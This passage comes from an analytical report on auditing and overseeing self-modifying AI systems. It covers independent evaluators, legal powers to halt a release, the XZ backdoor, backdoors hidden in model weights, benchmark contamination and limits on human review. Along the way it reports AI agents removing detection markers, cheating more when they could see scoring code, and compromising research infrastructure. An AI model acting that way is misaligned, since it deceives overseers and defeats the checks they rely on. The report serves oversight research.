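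After the crisis, American regulators required sellers of certain complex bonds to give competing agencies the same data as the agency they had hired, so that the competitors could publish their own ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added yearly inspections of the agencies and told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which an independent body would choose which agency rates such bonds. The commission never adopted that system, and sellers still pay for most ratings, which leaves the original incentive largely in place.

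The equivalents for AI would be equal access for several evaluators, rules requiring them to publish, and a common fund. Siegel-Singh and Anthropic both support having companies and governments pay into such a fund. It would make an evaluator's income depend less on satisfying one company, but only if someone other than that company also chooses the evaluator. METR's position shows that an evaluator with its own funding still depends on the company for access.

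Company-paid audits have advantages while no pool exists. AI companies can give evaluators far more access than the law currently does. The audits can also start at once, and Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent. The money could also help the field, which has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent checks on AI companies. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's contract is not exclusive. With more AI clients, Accenture might come to depend less on Anthropic.

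Auditors who are both expert and completely independent are hard to find, however they are paid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to audit an AI company will probably have crossed paths with those who work there. Barring everyone with a past connection might leave nobody qualified to do the job. OpenAI's protocols instead include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

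The argument from speed is weaker, because a company that sets the timetable can also make an audit too short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine the Astra model over five business days before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

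### Who can halt a release?

Embedded evaluators can inspect, advise and, within limits, publish. They can put pressure on a company this way, but they cannot require it to wait. Anthropic has said it will keep training and releasing frontier models while evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model, Astra 6.1, that autumn, but it made that decision itself because it judged the model unreliable.

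Under the White House accord, each company selects its own auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its November agreements towards its commitments under the accord. A company that ignored a bad finding might embarrass itself and the White House, but breaking its promise would not be illegal.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In autumn 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors. These laws could make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified or deferential auditor, but evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and define what counts as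 an adequate audit. Until the state decides, the scope of an audit depends largely on what the company and its auditor agree to examine.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit would suit a company that releases a few models a year better than a system that changes itself every day. With 20 modifications a day and the risk per modification assumed earlier, the system would almost certainly break its constraints at least once between audits.

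The European Union has the clearest power to act on a bad result. Its AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, but since August 2026 the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check whether the developer is meeting its duties under the Act or to investigate a serious risk. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then call on the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it if it does not comply.

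When the European Commission examines a model, the developer neither chooses the examiner nor makes the final decision about what happens next. But the Commission has to gather evidence and reach a decision before it can act, which may take far longer than an automated change to the model. Taking a model off the European market also might not stop a company from using it internally to help build the next one.

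A government could run the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch. It also argues that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other obligations real consequences. Liability might make a company listen to an auditor who has no power to stop it, because ignoring a written warning would look bad in court. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, and the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

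Making audits compulsory carries a risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a researcher at the center, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. Auditors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent audits from becoming a performance.

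When a constraint must hold after every modification, the power to delay a change is more useful than the power to punish a developer later. A regulator could appoint an auditor and require its approval for any change to the system's tests, monitors or improvement procedure before the new version is used. Routine changes could go ahead without that approval. Auditors would need a deadline, so that they could not block a harmless change by doing nothing.

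## What does public code reveal?

Auditors inside an AI company see what the company agrees to show them, whereas anyone can read public code at any time and publish what they find. The usual argument for relying on public code is that, among many readers, someone will notice a fault. The programmer Eric Raymond named this idea Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Goertzel and Pitt apply the idea to AI and add that it is very hard for a closed project to get the same level of criticism as a public one.

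If each of $N$ readers independently has a chance $p$ of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each reader's chance of finding the fault, $p$, is 1 percent, 100 readers have a 63 percent chance of finding it between them, and 500 have a chance above 99 percent. But $N$, the number of readers, includes only people who read the faulty code, and there may be none. Someone who hides a fault on purpose also tries to bring $p$ close to zero.

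### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is an open-source compression package that many Linux systems use. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in it that targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

The preparation took more than two years, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and went on to do useful work. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and urged him to hand over control. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

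On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor, disguised as compressed test files. The project already had many such files, and its notes explained that many were made by hand, so there was no better source code to read than the files themselves. The package released for download the next day included a script that unpacked the hidden code and built it into the library. That script was not in the public repository, so someone could have read every script there without seeing the step that activated the backdoor.

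The hidden files had been public for 34 days when Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor on 28 March. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) writes that he is not a security researcher, and that he had noticed logins using too much processor time and errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login on his machine took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux.

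Red Hat's Linux distributions had shown Valgrind errors since 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a decoy fix, and a day later replaced the hidden files with new versions that removed the real cause. In the accompanying note, Jia Tan wrote that the new files would be easier to reproduce. This explanation sounded as innocent as the comment on the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

Supporters of open code can fairly count Freund's discovery as a success. Raymond's law covers people who test software as well as those who read its code. Public code let Freund trace a half-second delay to a specific line in a file, and he published his analysis so others could check it. A customer of a closed product could only have reported the slow logins and waited for the vendor to investigate.

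But the discovery depended on the attacker's mistakes. The delay came from a slow search through the server's memory, and a faster backdoor would not have given that clue. The timing was also lucky, because the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux, so the attacker had little chance to use them.

The attacker, Jia Tan, also had to become a maintainer, and a project can publish its code without giving strangers that power. In a network of self-modifying agents, that power would be harder to withhold because the agents are themselves contributors. The network could at least build every release directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began to do for XZ after the backdoor was discovered, and refuse files that nobody can read.

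### What reading can and cannot establish

"Open" can refer to several different things, and a developer may publish some of them without the others:

| Published item | What outsiders can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Which tools the model can use and which checks limit it | What the model will try to do |
| Training code | How the developer trained the model and what the training rewarded | What the model learned |
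| Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from | Which examples had an effect |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input they try, or after further training | How it responds to inputs nobody tries |
| Log of modifications | What changed, when, and with what score | Changes that nobody recorded |

Consider a complete agent in ten lines of Python:

```python
from model_api import ask
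from tools import run
rules = "Never pass a user's private data to a third party."
log = [rules, input("Task: ")]
while True:
    command = ask("model-7", log)
    if command == "done":
        break
    result = run(command)
    log += [command, result]
```

The program gives the model a rule and a task. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the log for the next round. Anyone with a little programming experience can follow this code, but reading it does not show whether the model will obey the rule. One version of `model-7` might always obey it, while another might email a customer list to a stranger whenever a task mentions an invoice. The company that hosts the model could replace one version with the other without changing any of the program's ten lines.

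A reader can still see from the program that nothing checks a command between the line that requests it and the line that runs it. Every result also goes back to `ask`, so if another company hosts the model, private data may reach that company even when the model behaves perfectly. A reader could propose running the model locally and blocking network access in `run`. If the block works, commands cannot send data over the network, whatever the model outputs. Readers can establish limits like this much more reliably than they can predict what a model will do within them.

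The scaffold may contain very little. In Hyperagents, for example, the self-editing agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify the codebase, so almost everything that decides which modification comes next is in the model's weights.

Two older results show that inspection can miss backdoors. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can add a backdoor to other programs and to new copies of itself while its own source code looks clean. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will detect. Under the same assumptions, they proved that some simple kinds of model can hide a backdoor from every efficient detection method, even one that uses the weights and training data.

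Goldwasser's result means that publishing weights is not enough to reassure people who distrust whoever trained the model. They would also need evidence about the training. The result concerns deliberate sabotage, so ordinary faults may still be detectable.

### Checking that the published system is the one running

The XZ attack worked because the release package differed from the public repository. Users of a self-modifying system have the same problem on a larger scale, because they need to know that the program was built from the code they can read, that the record of modifications is genuine, and that the machine handling their requests runs the published version.

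A reproducible build lets other people check that a program came from its published source code. The developer publishes the source and the exact versions of the tools used to build it. Other people repeat the build on their own machines and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one byte of a file changes. If everyone gets the same hash, the program came from that source. The check takes little more computing than an extra build, although developers may have to do a lot of work to remove differences such as timestamps.

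The comparison has to start from the right files, because rebuilding XZ from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release packages normally contain some files that the repository lacks, so the difference alone would not have looked suspicious. Thompson's compiler would also pass the comparison if everyone who repeated the build used it. A matching hash also does not show whether the source is safe.

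Repeating the training of a large model is far harder. It costs as much as the original training, and the new weights may not match the originals even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In the standard 64-bit format, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting small differences can grow during training.

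A signed log protects the history of modifications. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, m_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $m_t$ describes the modification, its test scores and who approved it. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash will notice. At 20 modifications a day and one kilobyte per entry, a year's log takes only about seven megabytes, not counting the code itself. But a signed log can still be missing a modification or contain a false score. A signature also doesn't help if the signer is the attacker. Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer by 2024, so a valid signature would only have made the backdoored release look more trustworthy.

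Users can check what software a remote machine is running by requesting attestation, in which the machine's processor signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Users then compare this hash with the one from a reproducible build. Attestation adds little computation but requires suitable hardware and trust in its manufacturer. It gives weaker protection on a volunteer network, because the people with a reason to cheat have physical access to the processors.

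Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights, and the machine then supplies a proof that those weights produced a particular answer. The proof is quick to check, but Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that making one took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 100 model calls in an agent's task could take 25 hours.

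Spot checks take much less work when the weights are public. If a machine uses a substitute model for 1 percent of its answers, checkers who rerun 300 random answers have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the substitute. They must be able to distinguish a substitution from rounding error, and the machine must have no advance information about which answers they will choose.

*Proof-of-Learning* described a similar check for training in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in between, so that a checker can repeat selected stretches. The saved weights need a lot of storage, since one copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and 1,000 copies take 140 terabytes. Later researchers also found ways to forge such records with less computation than honest training requires. Reproducible builds and a signed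 log are practical now for a self-modifying system that edits only its scaffold, but there is not yet a practical way to prove that a large model came from the stated data.

### Building AI from readable code

One way to deal with weights that nobody can read is to use fewer of them. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes that language models should write AI systems as ordinary code. Each new feature or correction would arrive as a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can read and test before accepting it. The result should be easier to correct than a neural network. For example, if a program for ranking job applicants penalised women, reviewers could find the rule responsible and delete it without retraining anything.

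Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that was already superhuman before it used deep learning. Over about ten versions, it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. Ability can therefore grow greatly without the program becoming too long to read. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and nobody has written comparable code for recognising images or holding a conversation. Segerie and Gédéon don't know whether general abilities require large, densely connected networks or whether people and AI systems can break those abilities into separate, understandable parts, and they identify this as the crux of their proposal.

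In a small version tested on photographs of flowers, separate networks, each with fewer than 1,000 parameters, learned to recognise petals, the central disk, leaves and stems. Two tiny networks combined the results.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Combination of small networks | 76% |
| Single network of similar size, trained in the ordinary way | 92% |

The researchers could replace the petal network with another without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair such a system part by part. Still, the combined system made three times as many errors as the ordinary one. Its parts were also neural networks rather than plain code, and the researchers had to sort the training images by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

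Segerie and Gédéon say that safety is the weaker half of their argument. Writing such a system would take a very capable coding model, which developers can currently build only with deep learning. Developers would keep that model in a laboratory and release only the code it writes, after checking it. The model would then be in Jia Tan's position, as a productive contributor whose motives reviewers can't see. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that deep deception is not a serious concern, but XZ is a reason to doubt that. Reviewers would also have to test the files containing any small networks left in the program, because they can't read them.

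The proposal would also remove much of what makes a system self-modifying. Reviewers would approve the whole program before its release, and the program would not learn afterward. It would gain new abilities only through further reviewed changes, which again raises the question of how much code people can review.

Requiring plain code makes more sense for selected parts of a system. The components that block network access, record modifications and decide which version to install are all ordinary programs. A network could require these programs to be human-readable even if the model they control remains opaque.

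### The released logs of Hyperagents

Hyperagents is a good example of openness about modifications. Zhang and colleagues recorded every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and test result, and released the logs for auditing. Their repository stores each generation as a set of code changes with its scores and ancestry. Outsiders can therefore trace a surprising score back to the edit that caused it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did with the removed markers.

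For example, the paper reviewer mentioned earlier began accepting 94 percent of papers, and its accuracy fell from 61 percent in generation 64 to 52 percent in generation 66. In its notes, the system attributed the problem to phrases in the reviewer's prompt such as "critical yet fair". Readers can check this explanation by looking up when the phrase entered the prompt, seeing how the acceptance rate changed, and rerunning the reviewer without it.

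Outsiders cannot repeat the whole Hyperagents run exactly, because the models behind it are closed, their providers may change them, and their outputs vary from one call to the next. Zhang and colleagues say they released the logs, prompts and agents to support reproduction despite these problems. Outsiders can therefore examine what happened in detail, but they still depend on the providers for the models that proposed the edits.

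Openness was also easy in this experiment because the researchers controlled the only copy, ran it in a sandbox, and had no commercial reason to hide failures. A deployed agent's logs would contain users' private data, and removing that data could also remove the evidence an auditor needs. A network could publish the code changes and scores while letting only auditors see the conversations.

### Published tests become targets

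AI systems can also read publicly released code and tests. A system may find a published test while it works, or its next model may train on web pages that contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues hid their final test tasks from the agents during the experiment, but their release lists which tasks they used for training and testing. Publishing these lists is good scientific practice, but it makes the tasks less useful for testing future models.

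Public code can reveal even the solutions and tests for a coding benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine's main coding scores. A model doesn't see the tests used to grade its solution, but the original fixes and tests are public because the 12 Python projects that the problems come from adopted them long ago.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. When given only a problem's identification code, Gemini recalled details of both the description and the fix, including the line numbers of the change.

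This kind of knowledge raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a parameter around that time.

A model can memorize the answers to public test problems without anyone cheating, because developers train models on public code that includes those answers. In a self-modifying system, selection would add to the problem. If the evaluator uses public problems, a version that remembers the answers will beat one that is better at programming.

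OpenAI's researchers also checked the tests themselves. They took 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% |
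| Other | 5.1% |

The 138 problems were the ones most likely to have flaws, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of them are flawed, which is 16 percent of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

The two faults make each other worse. A correct solution can fail because it uses a different function name from the original, while a model that has memorized the original will pass.

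OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. For 9.4 percent of tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. When tests check whether a system obeys a constraint, weak tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones because they let through a version of the system that breaks the constraint.

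### Hidden tests against open ones

OpenAI now wants more privately written tests, such as GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. Hiding the tests keeps models from memorising them, but it also prevents the kind of audit that exposed flaws in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers found those flaws by reading each task's description, tests and original fix side by side. OpenAI has a stake in the findings because the benchmark ranked its models, but it published examples that anyone can compare with the public projects. If the tests had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust whoever held them.

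Secrecy also protects a test less with repeated use, because a system that keeps changing until it passes may fit the test without ever having read it. Zhang and colleagues recommend held-out tests, periodic test updates and human oversight.

A network could combine the two approaches by hiding each test for a limited time. Before using a set of tests, the network's operators would publish a hash of the whole set. While the tests were hidden, independent auditors could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The operators would later retire the tests and publish them, and anyone could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the tests and recalculate the scores.

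New tests take a lot of expert work. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were chosen from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts. That makes 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept. Replacing 50 problems a month at that rate would take about 510 reviews a month, and the original reviews still missed many flaws.

Some checks don't need secrecy. A block on network access should work just as well after the system has read the code for it, and publishing that code lets people find flaws in it. But a test that looks for leaks in 200 sample conversations needs to keep them secret, because a system that knows the conversations can behave well in those and leak data elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to publish the constraint and the code that enforces it, and to hide the sample cases until they are no longer used. Scoring code may also need to stay hidden from the system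 while it is in use, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cheated more often when they could see the checking functions.

If publication is delayed, people may find a flaw in the test only after it has approved hundreds of versions. The network would need to keep those versions and run the corrected test on them, starting with the ones whose descendants are still in use.

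## Can people keep up with automated changes?

Anyone may read public code, but somebody has to find the time to do it. Suppose that ten reviewers each read ten changes a day. If a system makes 500 changes a day, they cover 20 percent of them. Once output has doubled twice, to 2,000 changes a day, the same reviewers cover 5 percent. If $N$ reviewers each read $r$ changes a day and the system makes $M$, the share they cover is

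$$c = \frac{N r}{M}$$

up to a maximum of 100 percent. Every time $M$ doubles, the network must double its reviewers or their speed to stay where it was.

The risk of reviewing only some changes depends on how often a fault repeats. If reviewers read 5 percent of changes and notice the fault in 80 percent of the faulty changes they read, they have a 4 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If the system repeats the same kind of fault in 50 changes, they have an 87 percent chance of catching at least one of them. Reading a small sample therefore works fairly well for detecting repeated faults, but it will usually miss a fault that occurs once, which is enough to break a constraint that must never fail.

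Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing what to read. If 25 of the 500 daily changes affect the system's tests, monitors or improvement procedure, ten reviewers can read all 25 and spend four times as long as usual on each. If output quadruples, they can still read every change of this kind at normal speed. But somebody has to sort the changes correctly, and a harmful change can look routine, as the removal of the detection markers did.

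### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. With eight times as much code, a daily review that once took an hour would take a full working day. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are close to the right measure of a reviewer's workload, because unnecessary code also takes time to read.

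Public code is growing even faster. According to the same report, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, received about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. If many readers are supposed to find the faults, there would need to be about 14 times as many of them just to keep attention per commit the same.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

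An automated monitor screens every action these agents take before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. People could not have done this job. Even at one decision per second, judging a billion would have taken about 1,650 people working full time all month.

A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 to people, so people see one flagged transcript in 2,000. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would require about 420 full-time staff. That is expensive but conceivable for a company that runs 30,000 agents, so the small number of human readers is partly a choice.

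Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had been doing less work in total than the people.

### Signs that people read less

None of these figures measures how much of the agents' work people understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no leading AI company that publishes such a measure. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who in July 2026 placed Anthropic at a stage where people step in only in exceptional cases. This is hard to reconcile with Der Spiegel's report, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's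 developers check AI-written code line by line. Practice may differ between teams, or it may have changed.

Better evidence comes from open-source AI projects, whose reviews are public. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the later period than in the earlier one. By then, at least 17 percent of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher because much AI use leaves no trace.

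People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI, the same share as in 2024. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 points lower, although this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The biggest drop was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes each. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30 percent by the end. In projects that stayed active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40 percent.

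Comments per thousand lines also fell, to 46 percent of the 2024 rate for changes without traces of AI and to 36 percent for AI-assisted ones. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced attention, which may be right. But if the amount of code rose 2.8-fold while comments per line fell to 46 percent, the total number of comments rose by about 30 percent. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of contributors. Reviewers may be working harder than before and still falling behind. Newer code may also need fewer comments, or AI tools may now make the routine ones. Open-source projects are also an imperfect guide to what happens inside companies.

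Relying on AI may also make reviewers worse at reviewing. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers learned a new software library with or without AI help. Those who had help were worse at understanding the library, reading code and finding bugs, and on average were not significantly faster. If the same is true of reviewers who rely on AI all day, $r$, the number of changes each can properly read, would fall while $M$ rises.

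Colleagues also have less informal contact. OpenAI reports fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because so few researchers came. This saves time, but it also removes chances for a second person to look at an experiment and ask what it was for.

### Is AI really running the research?

Some evidence suggests that people still firmly control the work. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents succeeded at, a person had to intervene at least once. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and that high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what agents write.

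Anthropic compared its models' judgement with its researchers' at points in real work sessions where the researcher had to decide what to do next. Its best model proposed a better next step in 64 percent of the 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour. The models did better in only about 20 percent of the 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well. A Claude model judged which step was better, so the comparison itself relies on AI.

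The companies also do not claim that research has sped up as much as code output. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model is below Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI and is "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Experts disagree about how far AI will automate research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says some observers expect fully automated research and weaker human control, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

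A company's own assessment of automated research deserves some caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to provide much information about risk. METR also objected that research could speed up substantially well before AI automates all of it.

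I think that last objection settles most of the disagreement, at least for the purpose of review.

Even if 30,000 agents are each worse than a good researcher, together they can write more than anyone can read. Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. A person who intervenes because a result looks wrong may not have understood the code behind it.

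In one sense, people can always keep up, because a company can make every change wait for review. But Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck, and compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 80 days of building and testing and 20 days of human review. If AI makes the building and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them for review. Skipping review would have shortened the original project by a fifth, but it would shorten the faster one by more than two thirds, from 28 days to 8. As the rest of the work speeds up, review takes a larger share of the time, and the temptation to skip it grows.

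### Making changes wait

The most direct response is to forbid unapproved changes. In 2024, AI scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that AI systems may copy or improve themselves only if people explicitly approve and take part.

People can realistically check every change a small system makes. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 modifications, which one person reading ten a day could have checked in eight working days. At a large company, whether people can keep up depends on what needs approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's view that requiring manual approval of every agent action creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but the view holds at a billion decisions a month, because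 people who had to approve that many would soon be clicking without reading.

Approval makes more sense for changes that affect many later ones, such as a new training method or a new version of the monitor. Bodkin and colleagues argue that even then, approval means nothing if the person giving it does not understand the change.

They would keep requiring human oversight until a developer can present a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. A safety case could greatly reduce how much reviewers have to read, since they would examine one argument about a training run instead of every change within it. But the argument would have to cover all those changes, and developers would need to revise it whenever the training process or its monitors changed. Researchers have sketched a safety case for using powerful models that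 might be working against their developers, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated one.

Another proposal is a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A three-month delay would give auditors time to finish their work before the model started changing other systems. After the delay, though, the model would produce changes just as quickly as it would have without one, and there would be just as many changes for each reviewer to check.

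OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 gave people time to repair a specific problem. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the experiments it ran with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August were meant to test the new protections.

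A narrower restriction in August did less to slow work. OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of that drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work with, which was its purpose, but researchers seem to have carried on with other models. To give reviewers time to catch up, a network would have to limit the total number of changes, because a limit on one version would move the work to the others.

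Competition makes any pause harder to sustain. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would mostly change who is ahead. An agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. It would also need a way to detect cheating, and Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

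### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking whether the people responsible for a change understand it. In their comprehension audits, independent experts question a team about its work, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

The auditors examine a "contribution", such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment, which may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. The auditors choose a contribution, study its code, records and results without telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. In the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions, and must say if an answer rests on something it learned afterwards.

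The standard of understanding varies with the subject. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. Good familiarity with the results and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can.

A team that fails must pause any release that depends on the work until it has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the company must suspend the unit's right to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. To encourage honest answers, the company must not punish individuals for failing.

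The attraction of this scheme is that it does not require auditors to keep pace with output. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed for a chance $p$ of finding at least one failure is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

rounded up. The total number of contributions does not appear in the formula:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
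|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company could therefore double its output without needing more audits to discover that a quarter of its teams no longer understand their work. Rare failures take more audits to find. If 1 percent of contributions would fail, the company would need 230 audits to have a 90 percent chance of finding one.

Each audit also takes a lot of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for about three months, or 1,000 hours in total, which is about 45 hours of expert work per audit. At the pilot's rate of two a week, 230 audits would take more than two years. The company would spend about 150 hours on the pilot, or seven hours per audit, so a shortage of qualified auditors looks like a bigger obstacle than the burden on researchers.

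Nobody has tried any of this yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature, and that a pilot that found no gaps could not show whether the staff understood everything or the audits had missed the gaps. The auditors could also depend on the company for money or access, like the embedded evaluators described earlier.

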